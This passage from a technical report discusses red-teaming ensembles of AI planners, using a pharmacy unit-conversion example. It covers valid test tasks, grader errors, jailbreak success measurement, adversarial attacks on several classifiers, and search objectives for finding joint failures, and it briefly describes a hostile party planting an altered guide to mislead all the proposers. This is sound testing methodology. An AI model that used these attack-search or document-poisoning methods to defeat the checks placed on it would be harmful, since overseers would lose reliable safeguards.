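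They then measured how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, corrected for chance. Pairs that were further apart on the compression measure shared fewer failures. With the models' accuracy and the distance in meaning held fixed, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The shared-failure score was about half as high for the most different pairs (0.086) as for the most similar pairs (0.167).

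Difference in meaning by itself predicted almost nothing (correlation −0.019, with an interval that included zero). With the compression measure held fixed, the correlation rose to +0.160. Tieman and Markou warn against reading this as harm from diverse meanings, because the two measures overlap so heavily that holding one fixed leaves little of the other to interpret.

The five pharmacy plans would look varied on a measure of meaning, but none of their differences affects whether anyone checks the units. Testers should therefore not skip searching an ensemble because its plans read differently. The compression measure takes little compute and needs no access to a model's internals, so it could help testers choose which model to add. But a correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, and Tieman and Markou studied pairs of models without tools. They did not test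 whether choosing distant models makes a whole ensemble safer.

### Planning tasks that defeat many models

The closest evidence on plans comes from *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026). Twenty models, including several of the strongest available in October 2026, received the documents for ten invented military crises. Each model had to write a mission analysis, the step in which planners work out the tasks, limits, risks and open questions before anyone proposes a course of action. The best model met 62% of the 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements that experts had written.

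Models met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those that they had to infer. Every model showed this decline. About 60% of the missed requirements were omissions, and this share hardly varied between models, though the automatic sorting left 28% of the missed requirements unclassified. Models were especially weak at anticipating the decisions a situation would later force.

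The models have similar averages but may have missed different requirements. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues don't report how much the missed requirements overlap, but they have published the verdict on every requirement for every model. Counting the requirements that all twenty models missed would be an easy first step.

*Plan-and-Patch* (2026) reports an overlap in failures, but only for two planners. One was a diffusion model, which refines a whole text at once, and the other wrote from left to right. On 100 tasks from a text-based crafting game, both failed on 21, only the diffusion planner on 16, and only the left-to-right planner on 13. If the failures were independent, about 12.6 joint failures would be expected. In the study's second environment, a set of household tasks, shared failures depended heavily on the kind of task. Both planners failed on 12 of 18 tasks that involved inspecting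 an object under a light, but on only 3 of 24 that involved putting an object somewhere.

Omission is the main problem only in some tasks. In *PlanningBench* (2026), which sets tasks with explicit constraints, wrong calculations or assignments made up 61% to 84% of each model's errors, while omitted constraints made up at most 20%. Models seem to mostly remember the requirements a task states, but sometimes get the arithmetic wrong. A single mistake can make a plan incorrect. In *DeepPlanning* (2026), the best model satisfied most individual requirements, but only 35% of its travel plans were correct throughout.

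Older reports that language models cannot plan are a poor guide to where current models fail. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 formal planning tasks, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. Performance fell when they replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with uninformative ones. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from several developers failed at a sliding-tile puzzle in the same two ways, losing track of the board and repeating moves despite an instruction not to. Newer models may have overcome these failures, so a quick check is worthwhile before building a search around them.

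### Where to start

The causes below are in order of how strong the evidence is and how directly it applies to plans. A lower-ranked cause could still do more harm in a particular organisation.

1. Missing premises. These are facts that a task leaves out, or requirements that follow from it but that nobody states. Every model in the study by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues was weakest on requirements it had to infer, and two of the hardest Colombian questions lacked a necessary document. The pharmacy task belongs here, since nothing in it asks for a check on units. Testers can make more such tasks by deleting the sentence that states a necessary precaution, or by splitting two related facts between documents.

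2. Familiar methods with rare exceptions. The circle mistake is the clearest case, and the edge cases studied by Nogueira and colleagues point the same way, but all of this evidence comes from code. A tester could list the standard methods in a field, write down what each one assumes, and set tasks in which the assumption is false. Counting records before and after a move assumes that a record which arrives still means the same thing.

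3. Ambiguous goals. The interceptor specification produced some shared failures of this kind, and ambiguity is the likely cause of one Colombian question that every model missed. "No more than an hour of downtime" might mean an hour for each ward or an hour in total. Ambiguity leads to joint failure only when every proposer settles on the reading that the user did not intend, so testers need to know which reading that is.

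4. Errors in shared sources. If all five proposers read the same outdated manual, they may all copy its mistake. There is partial evidence that they would. The military documents contained unconfirmed reports and figures that didn't agree, and models made roughly a quarter of the specific wrong moves that the experts had listed, which included treating a moderately confident claim as established fact. That a false statement would mislead every proposer at once is still conjecture.

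5. Common tools or prompts. This is mostly conjecture for planners, although the earlier work on Fermi estimates found that runs using the same version of a prompt shared a bias. The finding by Nogueira and colleagues that new prompts barely reduce shared failure doesn't show that a defective shared prompt is harmless. Testers can check cheaply by giving one proposer a different search tool or prompt and running the failed task again.

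6. Rare domains. Also conjecture. The drop that Corrêa and colleagues saw with uninformative names suggests that planners lean on familiar vocabulary, but a renamed task is not the same as an unusual industry. In a rare domain, five plans may fail for five unrelated reasons, which leaves developers no single cause to repair, and experts who can grade the plans will be hard to find.

An attacker model may miss the same errors as the proposers, so the first examples under each heading should come from people who do the work. For example, a pharmacist who has caught a microgram dose entered as milligrams can supply a better starting task than a model that doesn't look for that error.

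## Defining a valid test task and a failed plan

Before a search begins, testers have to decide which tasks the attacker may use and what counts as a failed plan. If they wait until they have seen the results, they can get almost any number of joint failures by adjusting the definitions.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that a reported success rate for *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to make a model comply with a harmful request, means little without a threat model. A threat model specifies what counts as success, what mix of goals the attacks pursue, and under what conditions the attacker works. For an ensemble of proposers, the equivalents are the definition of a failed plan, the mix of tasks, and the limits on the attacker.

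### Which tasks to allow

In the ordinary version of the pharmacy task, the request describes both databases accurately. A joint failure on such a task can happen without bad luck or an attacker, so it is the most direct evidence about everyday use. But the task must be one that a real user might send, and an attacker that gains from failures may start to favour contrived requests, such as ones with forty interlocking constraints. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. Of the ten about political activities, complying with one would clearly have broken OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Testers can guard against contrived tasks by asking a practitioner whether each task is realistic before she sees the proposers' results.

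The request may also contain a mistake. Suppose somebody in the pharmacy wrongly writes that the old database stores every dose in milligrams. All five plans may be reasonable given that statement and still produce the thousandfold overdose. If the proposers could have discovered the error, such as from sample records in the task or by planning to inspect the data first, the joint failure shows that they all trust background information too readily. If they had no way to discover it, the fault is in the hospital's documents, and changing the proposers won't help.

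Finally, a hostile party may plant material, for example by altering a migration guide that all five proposers read so that it says unit checks are unnecessary. A joint failure then shows that one person with access to one document can defeat the ensemble, but not how often this will happen, which depends on whether anyone tries. Testers need to state what the hostile party can change, since editing a public web page is much easier than editing a hospital's own records.

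These finds call for different repairs, so testers should count them separately.

A test should also fix the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a study that drew 392 responses to each prompt and scored the most promising one, but allowed a rival method only one response. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts. Likewise, if all five proposers fail together in only 1% of rounds on some task, an attacker who may repeat the task 392 times has the same 98% chance of seeing a joint failure. The share of rounds in which all the plans failed is therefore more informative than knowing that it happened once.

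### Proving that a task can be solved

If a task has no sound plan, every proposer fails and testers learn nothing about the proposers' weaknesses. Each task therefore needs a *reference plan*, a plan known to succeed.

Researchers have unknowingly tested models on impossible tasks before. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles, including one in which pairs of characters cross a river in a small boat. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) pointed out that models scored zero on some versions because six or more pairs cannot cross in a three-seat boat. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated the experiment using only solvable versions. The original researchers also narrowed their analysis to fewer than six pairs, but replied that most models already failed at three pairs, where an 11-move solution exists. The error did not overturn their main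 finding, but it would do more damage in a search for joint failure, because every proposer fails an impossible task every time and an attacker would rank that task among its best discoveries.

A proposer must also be able to reach the reference plan from the information in the task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a set of 500 programming problems that each came with a known fix and had passed review by three experts. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. For one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared in the known fix but not in the description, so the known fix passed but a programmer who chose any other name would have failed.

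A good precaution is to give the task to an expert who hasn't seen the reference plan. If she can't write a sound plan from the same materials, the task needs repair.

Tasks with missing premises can still be valid, and they are among the most promising places to search. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats a missing assumption as a fault in an exam question if the answer depends on it and readers cannot clearly infer it. A plan, unlike an exam answer, can include a step to find the missing information. If the pharmacy's request doesn't mention units, the reference plan can begin by inspecting the records or asking the pharmacist. Testers can also include a goal that is impossible as stated, provided the grader accepts a reply that says so.

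For formal planning problems, software can supply the proof. *LexiCon* (2025) generates tasks with constraints and finds the cost of the best solution to each one in the process. For most practical jobs, testers need either a reference plan written by an expert or a job that somebody has already completed successfully.

Reference plans can be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions, had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a wider review of the same exam, lists other defects, such as omitted conditions and incomplete answers. Testers can catch some errors by running the grader on the reference plan and on a copy without its critical step. In the pharmacy example, the grader should pass the plan with the unit check and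 fail the copy without it.

### Ways to grade a plan

There are five main ways to decide whether a plan has failed.

| Method | What it can detect | Typical errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal validator | Impossible steps, broken rules and unmet goals | Ignores anything outside its rules | Writing the rules; each check is then cheap |
| Simulation | Harmful effects of steps, including unexpected interactions | Misses effects that the simulator leaves out | Building and running the simulator |
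| Checklist of required steps | Omissions that somebody anticipated | Fails sound alternatives; misses unlisted omissions | Expert time for each new task |
| Model grader | Many kinds of flaw in ordinary prose | Varies between runs; may share the proposers' blind spots | Low for each plan |
| Expert review | Flaws that require practical knowledge | Misses flaws outside the expert's knowledge | Often half an hour or more for each plan |

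A formal validator applies the plan's steps one at a time to a description of the starting state. It rejects the plan if a step is impossible or if the final state doesn't meet the goal. The checking is mechanical, so most errors come from translating the plan into formal language. For example, the validator in *LexiCon* replaces an action it doesn't recognise with the known action whose spelling is closest. This could hide an error in the plan or introduce a new one.

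Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, measured how much accuracy is lost when plans are translated for a formal checker, using a simplified version of PlanBench, a set of planning problems with fully stated rules. When GPT-5 judged plans directly, it was right 99.59% of the time. When it translated them for the checker, the result was right for 95.89% of the plans the checker could decide, and 6.87% remained undecided. The published precision and recall imply that translation and formal checking rejected about 6.7% of valid plans, compared with about 0.35% for direct judgement. Some translations also passed the checker without reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

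The 99.59% figure comes from small artificial worlds in which the task states every rule, whereas grading the pharmacy plans requires someone to think of an unstated rule about units.

Model graders look less reliable elsewhere. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini compared the same plans with reference answers three times. The highest and lowest success rates across the three gradings differed by an average of 6.8 percentage points over seven types of planning task, and by 12 points for one type. Some reference answers were also too restrictive, because the benchmark listed only one solution for scheduling tasks that could have several valid ones.

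Without a reference answer, model graders may be too lenient. *UQ* (2025) gave models questions with no known answers and used other models to screen the replies. Of the 144 questions with a reply that passed, human reviewers could check 91, and found that most of the models' replies were wrong. Graders that pass wrong replies would hide cases where several proposers fail at once.

In the pharmacy example, testers can simulate each plan by carrying it out on a copy of the database and comparing the doses before and after. This would reveal the overdose only if the copy included microgram doses and the comparison accounted for units. Other jobs are harder to simulate. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, found that on average only 47% of the lane-keeping failures from a search in one driving simulator also occurred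 in the others.

The tests that OpenAI audited work much like checklists and show how a checklist can reject good work. Of the 138 problems, 35.5% had tests that required a particular way of writing the solution, and 18.8% had tests for features that the problem description didn't request. A pharmacy checklist that required a unit-conversion table would have the same flaw, because a plan in which a pharmacist compares every old and new dose may be equally safe. "No patient's dose changes in the move" is a better requirement because it leaves the method open.

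Expert review is usually the final authority, but it is expensive and imperfect. Three experts had already approved each of OpenAI's problems, and the later audit used at least six engineers per case.

### Where to draw the line

Even a careful grader needs a rule for how bad a plan must be to count as failed. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming language models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They also applied eight automatic graders to the same 1,040 responses from two models. The reported attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator put it at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. On a five-point harm scale, counting only the top score instead of scores of three and above reduced the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

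Some differences were grader errors, such as flagging a refusal because it mentioned bombs. Others came from differing definitions, since some graders count any response that doesn't refuse, while others count only responses that could plausibly cause harm. Only one person supplied the human labels, so they are a reference point rather than the truth.

The choice of rule can matter even more for joint failure. Suppose each of five proposers fails on a task 10% of the time under a lenient rule and 20% of the time under a strict one. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 32 times higher under the strict rule, at 32 in 100,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

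Testers therefore need to decide in advance whether, say, a plan that exceeds the downtime limit by two minutes has failed. They should be wary of marking a plan as failed just because it is second best. *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (2026) found 15 questions that all 60 of its models answered wrongly, and most of those questions asked for the "best" or "most appropriate" option. It recommends that such questions include enough information to distinguish the options. A plan that meets the goal safely but costs slightly more than the reference plan still gives the evaluator a sound option.

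### Any failed plans, or the same wrong plan

The joint failure rate β counts every task on which all the plans fail, whatever the reasons, so it doesn't measure how likely the evaluator is to notice the failures. If one pharmacy plan has no backup, another exceeds the downtime limit and a third omits the unit check, comparing the plans may expose each flaw because the other plans avoid it, but comparison doesn't help in this way when all five omit the unit check.

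It makes sense to count all joint failures and record which ones share a decisive flaw. The wording of the plans is a poor guide to whether they share one, so testers can write a single correction, such as "convert every dose to milligrams before loading", and add it to each plan. If five plans failed and the correction fixes all of them, they had the same flaw. If it fixes only two, the other three have other problems.

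Nobody appears to have measured how often different planners share a decisive flaw. Ansari and colleagues provide related evidence from physics. They examined 45 questions on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts. On one, all four attempts correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers. On another, all four applied a rule about the centre of mass to fragments that could land at different times. A planner could easily make similar mistakes by solving a slightly different problem or using a sound method where its conditions don't hold. However, one model made all these attempts, so they don't show that different models would make the same mistakes.

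When proposers agree on a plan marked wrong, the grader may also be at fault, just as agreement pointed to faulty answer keys in Bradley's study. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, manually reviewed the multiple-choice questions that no model, or only one, had answered correctly, and found two mistakes in one exam's answer key. Shared failures, which would worry developers most, are therefore also among the results that most need a human check.

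### When one grader marks every plan

Suppose the true joint failure rate is 0.5%, and the grader misreads 1% of tasks and marks every plan for those tasks as failed. A set of 10,000 tasks would then include 50 real joint failures. The grader would also misread about 100 of the other 9,950 tasks, so it would report about 150 joint failures, two thirds of them false.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a general formula for a measured success rate, which for joint failure becomes

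measured rate = (share of real joint failures detected) × β + (share of other tasks wrongly flagged) × (1 − β)

In this example, the grader detects every real joint failure, so the measured rate is 1 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995, or about 1.5%. Although it misreads only 1% of the tasks without a joint failure, these misreadings are about twice as common as real joint failures.

As with the MATH-500 defects, the damage comes from a single error that fails every plan. If the grader instead failed each of five sound plans 1% of the time, independently of the others, it would fail all five once in 10 billion tasks.

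In an audit by Ansari and colleagues, physicists reviewed 250 questions from four benchmarks on which graders had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. They found real errors by the model in only 12. In 95 cases the grader had rejected a correct answer, and in the other 143 the question or its reference answer was defective. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity. The audit covered only physics answers from one model, but a count of joint failures selects cases in much the same way, by keeping only those on which every proposer appears to fail.

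A search makes the problem worse. The attacker receives the same reward for a task the grader misreads as for a real joint failure, so it will produce more of whichever is easier to find. Suppose that, after some practice, 5% of its tasks cause real joint failures and the grader mistakes 30% of the rest for joint failures. The search now finds real failures at ten times the original rate, but 85% of the failures it reports are false.

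Jailbreak research provides evidence of this effect. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled more than 6,000 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Four other judges assessed a balanced selection of these responses and did only slightly better than chance on average. The sample was unusually difficult because one judge had already flagged every response in it, but a search leaves testers with the same kind of sample. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and selects the response a judge rates most harmful. Against one model, this attack had the highest success rate before correction for the judge's errors and the lowest afterwards.

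A second grader helps if it makes different mistakes. If two graders each misread 1% of tasks independently, and testers count only the joint failures that both report, the share of apparent joint failures that are false drops from two thirds in the original example to about 2%. If the second grader also misreads half of the tasks that the first misreads, about half of the apparent joint failures are still false.

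Adding another language model with a similar prompt may therefore achieve little. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. A new grader that relies on the same reference plan will also repeat that plan's errors. Of the 238 false failures in the physics audit, 143 came from the question or reference answer, and a better grader using the same materials could have repeated them. For the pharmacy task, testers might have a model check each plan against a checklist, run the plan on a copy of the database, and have a different pharmacist choose the test records.

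During their search for failures, Sorokin and colleagues ran each driving test in two simulators and favoured tests that failed in both. This raised the share of failures that held across simulators from 47% to 70%. Running separate searches and combining the results afterwards gave 65%. They counted a failure as real if the simulators agreed, so these figures don't show how many would occur on a road.

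Requiring both graders to agree also means missing more real failures. If each grader independently detects 90% of real joint failures, both will detect only 81%. It is better to send disagreements to an expert than to discard them. Retesting an apparent joint failure on new samples rules out some chance results, but a grader that has misread the task will usually misread it again, and adding graders does not help if none of them recognises the failure.

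## Writing a search objective that rewards simultaneous failure

An attacker that generates tasks needs a score for each one so that it can keep the most promising and develop them further. This score is the search *objective*. An objective can look reasonable and still lead the attacker to use its whole search budget on tasks that leave the evaluator a sound plan.

### Mean, minimum and product

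Suppose an ensemble has three proposers and the attacker has found two valid tasks. Testers have sampled many plans for each task and know how often each proposer fails on it.

| Task | Proposer 1 | Proposer 2 | Proposer 3 | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.081 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.165 |

An attacker that maximises the mean would develop the first task, even though the third proposer nearly always handles it well. The second task scores higher on both the minimum and the product.

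As in the formula for β, the product is the chance that all the proposers fail when each draws one plan, provided the draws are independent once the task is fixed. All three plans would fail in about one round in twelve on the first task and one in six on the second.

The minimum is an upper limit on the product, because multiplying by more probabilities can't increase it. But the two can rank tasks differently. A task with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a higher minimum than one with (0.9, 0.9, 0.4), but its product is only 0.125, compared with 0.324. The minimum also rises only if the proposer least likely to fail becomes more likely to fail. The product rises if any proposer becomes more likely to fail, and a given increase in probability raises it most when it applies to the proposer least likely to fail. On the first task in the table, raising the third proposer's probability from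 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the product, while raising the first proposer's from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only a ninth.

The attacker has only a few plans from each proposer. Ten plans from each of three proposers can form 1,000 rounds, and multiplying the three observed failure fractions gives exactly the share of those rounds in which every plan fails. With independent draws, the product is right on average. The minimum of the observed fractions tends to be too low. For example, if three proposers each fail half the time and the attacker draws two plans from each, the observed minimum averages about 0.22, although the true minimum is 0.5.

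The product is therefore the better default. Whichever score the attacker uses, the top task out of hundreds will rank first partly by luck, so testers need to collect new plans for it before they report its failure rate.

### Attacks on several image classifiers

Much of the early work on defeating several models at once concerned *adversarial examples*, which are images changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. This work involved no planners, but it shows what goes wrong with averaging.

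Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, looked for a single change δ to an image that would fool K classifiers. Each classifier i has an *attack loss* Fᵢ(δ), which falls as the classifier comes closer to a mistake. An earlier method minimised the average loss, while Wang and colleagues minimised the largest loss, which is why their method is called min-max. If Fᵢ were 1 − pᵢ, where pᵢ is the failure probability, this would be the same as maximising the smallest pᵢ.

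To carry out the search, they give each classifier a weight wᵢ. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to 1. The problem becomes

minimise over δ, maximise over w: w₁F₁(δ) + … + w_K F_K(δ)

This is equivalent to minimising the largest loss, because a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the largest term. But putting all the weight on one classifier makes the search unstable. It works on the hardest classifier until another becomes harder, then switches, and may undo its earlier progress. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the weights move away from equality:

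(γ/2) × [(w₁ − 1/K)² + … + (w_K − 1/K)²]

For a fixed δ, setting the derivative for each weight to zero while keeping the sum at 1 gives the best weights:

wᵢ = 1/K + (Fᵢ − average loss) / γ

This holds as long as no weight is negative. Suppose four classifiers have losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8. With γ = 3, the weights are about 0.15, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.35, so the search concentrates on the harder classifiers but still gives the others some weight. A very large γ makes all the weights nearly equal, which brings back averaging. If γ is 0.1 or less, the fourth classifier gets all the weight.

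The algorithm doesn't solve for the best weights each time. It alternates between two small updates:

1. Holding the weights fixed, it adjusts the image to reduce the weighted loss, then trims the change if it exceeds the permitted size.
2. Holding the image fixed, it raises the weights of classifiers with high losses while the penalty pulls all the weights towards equality. It then corrects them so that none is negative and they sum to 1.

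Wang and colleagues tested the method on four small classifiers of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each pixel could change by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging fooled all four classifiers on 48.17% of images, and min-max did so on 90.16%.

Averaging did badly because it gives equal credit for progress on every classifier, so an attack can score well by fooling the easy ones even if it often fails on the two hardest, C and D. After the averaging attack, A and B each labelled at most about 1% of images correctly, but C still labelled 41% correctly and D 35%. Min-max reduced C's accuracy to 7% and D's to 6%, and A's and B's were each less than 1.5 percentage points higher than under averaging.

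The different goal is only part of the explanation. The mean success rate over the four classifiers, calculated from Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures, also rose from 81% to 96%. If averaging had found the highest possible mean success rate, no other attack could have beaten it on this measure. But the average loss was only a stand-in for success, and the adjustable weights seem to have made the search work better.

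The 48% to 90% improvement was also the largest in this test. Under three other limits on how much an image could change, averaging fooled all four classifiers on 69% to 84% of images, and min-max raised this to 89% to 95%. A better objective also can't make many targets easy to defeat together. In a related test, the same change had to fool a single network on every image in a group. For one of the networks, min-max raised success on groups of ten images from 0.4% to only 2.4%.

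Classifier D's weight rose to 0.45 early in the search and fell to 0.3 as the attack began to work on it, and the final weights ranked the four classifiers by how hard they were to attack. Similar weights for an ensemble of planners would show testers which proposer still produces sound plans.

*Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (Perdomo and Singer, 2019) also uses weights, but against a defender who picks one classifier at random. In each round, the attack finds the change that does best against the weighted set of classifiers. It then uses the *multiplicative weights* method, which multiplies each classifier's weight by a factor that is smaller the more the change fooled that classifier, so later rounds concentrate on the classifiers that were fooled least. The final attack chooses at random among the changes from all the rounds.

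In a test with five image networks and 100 photographs, the most accurate network was right 36% of the time after one round and 24.2% after repeated rounds. After a standard attack on the average of the networks' outputs, it was right 55% of the time.

A random mixture of attacks can mislead testers of an ensemble of planners. Suppose three tasks each defeat a different pair of the three proposers. Any single proposer fails on a randomly chosen task two times in three, but if all three proposers attempt it, the evaluator always has one sound plan to choose. The mixture therefore scores well even though none of its tasks defeats all three proposers. Testers can use the method's weights to guide a search, but they should score each task separately.

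Both methods normally use gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. Calculating them requires access to the model's internals. In *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020) worked without that access by nudging the input in random directions and observing how the loss changed. Their attack on two image classifiers did slightly worse than the version with gradients.

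This would help with proposers whose developers keep the internals private. But the method still needs an input that can change smoothly, and a written task can't. There is no halfway point between "micrograms" and "milligrams", for example. An attacker working on planning tasks has to write whole new versions of each task and use the objective to choose among them.

### Joint objectives since 2025

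An equivalent search against several language models is hard to find in work from 2025 and 2026, though one may exist. Recent studies often include many models but attack or measure them one at a time. For example, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated a separate failure probability for each of twelve models, but not how often they fail together.

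A closer recent example is Sorokin and colleagues' search across two driving simulators. Each test road gets one score per simulator, which is the furthest the car strays from the centre of its lane. Two further scores measure how much the simulators disagree and how different the road is from earlier ones. The search compares roads on each score separately rather than on the total. It favours a road if no other road does at least as well on every score and better on at least one.

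In the three-proposer example, this rule would keep both tasks, because each has a higher failure probability than the other for at least one proposer. This keeps the search from discarding a promising task too early. But with five proposers, few tasks would beat another on all five scores, so the rule would discard little and give the attacker less direction. The agreement score also needs care, because three proposers that each fail only 10% of the time would get a perfect score.

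Sorokin and colleagues scored candidates jointly across simulators during the search and found up to 3.4 times as many failures that held across simulators as a method that searched in each simulator separately and combined the results. This supports joint scoring, although they varied the simulator and not the system under test.

### When nearly every score is zero

The simplest joint objective scores a task 1 if every plan fails and 0 otherwise. If joint failures occur on 1 task in 10,000, an attacker that tries 500 random tasks has about a 95% chance of scoring 0 on all of them. The scores then provide no basis for choosing which task to develop further, a problem known as *sparse reward*.

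The product can have the same problem when the attacker draws only a few plans. On the task with probabilities (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), five plans from the third proposer will all be sound 59% of the time, and the estimated product is then zero. One remedy is to add one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each proposer's count. A proposer with no failures in five plans then gets an estimate of 1/7 instead of 0, so progress on the other proposers still changes the score. These adjusted figures are useful for steering the search, but testers shouldn't report them as failure rates.

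Another easy substitute is to count how many proposers fail, which is the same as using the mean with one plan from each proposer. It rewards tasks that four out of five proposers fail, even if the fifth never will.

More detailed grading can help the attacker detect partial progress. In the pharmacy example, a plan might score 0 if it converts every dose to the right unit, 0.5 if it only tells staff to "validate the data", and 1 if it has no relevant check. The attacker could try to maximize the lowest of the five plans' scores. A change to the task that makes the most careful planner replace its conversion step with a vague instruction would then count as progress, even before any plan has clearly failed.

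However, someone can only write this scale if they already know that units matter. A general score, such as a model grader's estimate of how much harm a plan would do, could apply to unfamiliar failures, but it may reward poor writing or missing detail instead of danger. It may also miss the pharmacy failure, because a grader without the unit rule might rate all five plans as excellent. Graded scores work best for failures that build up gradually and help much less when one missing fact makes five otherwise good plans dangerous.

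### Reaching a rare failure in stages

*Multilevel splitting*, also known as *subset simulation*, uses a graded score to reach rare events through a series of less rare ones. According to *SCARCE* (2026), which discusses its use in testing language models for safety, engineers have long used it to estimate how often structures fail. The method rests on a basic rule of probability. If no task can pass a later threshold without also passing the earlier ones,

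P(joint failure) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2, given 1) × P(pass 3, given 2) × P(joint failure, given 3)

A failure with probability 1 in 10,000 can then become four stages of about 1 in 10. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that sets the thresholds as it goes. For planning tasks, it might work like this:

1. Draw 1,000 tasks from the intended mix, run all the proposers on each, and give each task a graded score.
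2. Keep the 100 highest-scoring tasks, and use the lowest score among them as the first threshold.
3. Make small changes to these tasks to produce 900 new ones that also pass the threshold. If a change takes a task below it, keep the previous version.
4. Repeat from the second step until the threshold reaches joint failure.

With four stages, this requires testing 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 tasks and might end with about 100 joint failures, many of them close variants of one another. Testing 3,700 random tasks would find 0.37 joint failures on average.

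Eshra and colleagues used this method on language models, scoring each response by its length. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one setting, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens (short pieces of text) to 1,719, then 8,118 and finally 20,000. About a third of the samples in the last stage passed, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 evaluations, and random sampling would have produced only about one such response in that many.

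Eshra and colleagues compared the estimates with direct sampling in four cases and found that they agreed, but the researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. The prompts were artificial strings of 40 tokens rather than realistic requests, and changing the model used to generate them changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The probabilities therefore apply to the chosen prompts and not to everyday use.

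Response length is an unusually convenient score because it takes thousands of values and a computer can measure it instantly. Five proposers would write 18,500 plans for the 3,700 tasks, which is far too many for experts to grade. The method therefore depends on an automatic grader and on testers who check its results.

Coarse scores also produce ties, which Eshra and colleagues warn can bias the estimate. If the score is how many of five proposers fail, it has only six possible values, and hundreds of tasks could tie at the cutoff when the attacker chooses the top 100. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) notes that too few samples in a stage can also make the estimate inaccurate and highly variable.

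The estimate is valid only if the new tasks follow the original mix, restricted to tasks that pass the threshold. Eshra and colleagues ensure this by accepting or rejecting each change under a fixed statistical rule. A language model that freely rewrites tasks may instead drift towards unusual requests. The stages can still help it find joint failures, but multiplying the four fractions no longer gives a valid estimate of β.

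A high-scoring task also has to be a useful step towards joint failure. If the worst failures come from tasks on which every plan looks good until the last moment, the first stage may discard the tasks that testers most need to find. Keeping a random share of low-scoring tasks reduces this risk but slows the search.

A related method helps when one proposer fails on a task only occasionally. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes keeping the prompt fixed and sampling more continuations of partly written responses that seem more likely to end in the rare event. If every other proposer fails on a task, this could help testers tell whether the last one fails 1 time in 1,000 or practically never. The method uses signals from inside the model, so testers can't use it on every proposer.

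### Attacking one proposer and checking the rest

One way to generate fewer plans is to search for tasks that defeat one proposer, then run only those tasks on the others. With five proposers, this avoids four fifths of the plans for every task that the first one handles well. Researchers say that a failure *transfers* when it also occurs on another model.

In principle, the approach need not miss any joint failures, because each one is also a failure of the first proposer. It works well when most of that proposer's failures are shared. In the earlier common-cause example, about one in five of any proposer's failures was joint, so fifty failures from one proposer would include about ten joint ones. But if each proposer fails on 5% of tasks and β is 1 in 10,000, only one in 500 of a proposer's failures is joint, and fifty would probably include none.

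By about 2017, researchers knew that attacks on one image classifier often fooled others, but the rate varies widely. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, put the share that transfers at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and data. Fooling every model in a group is also much harder than fooling one other model. When Perdomo and Singer attacked each of their five networks separately and chose the attack that did best against the whole set, for 99 of the 100 photographs at least one network still gave the right label.

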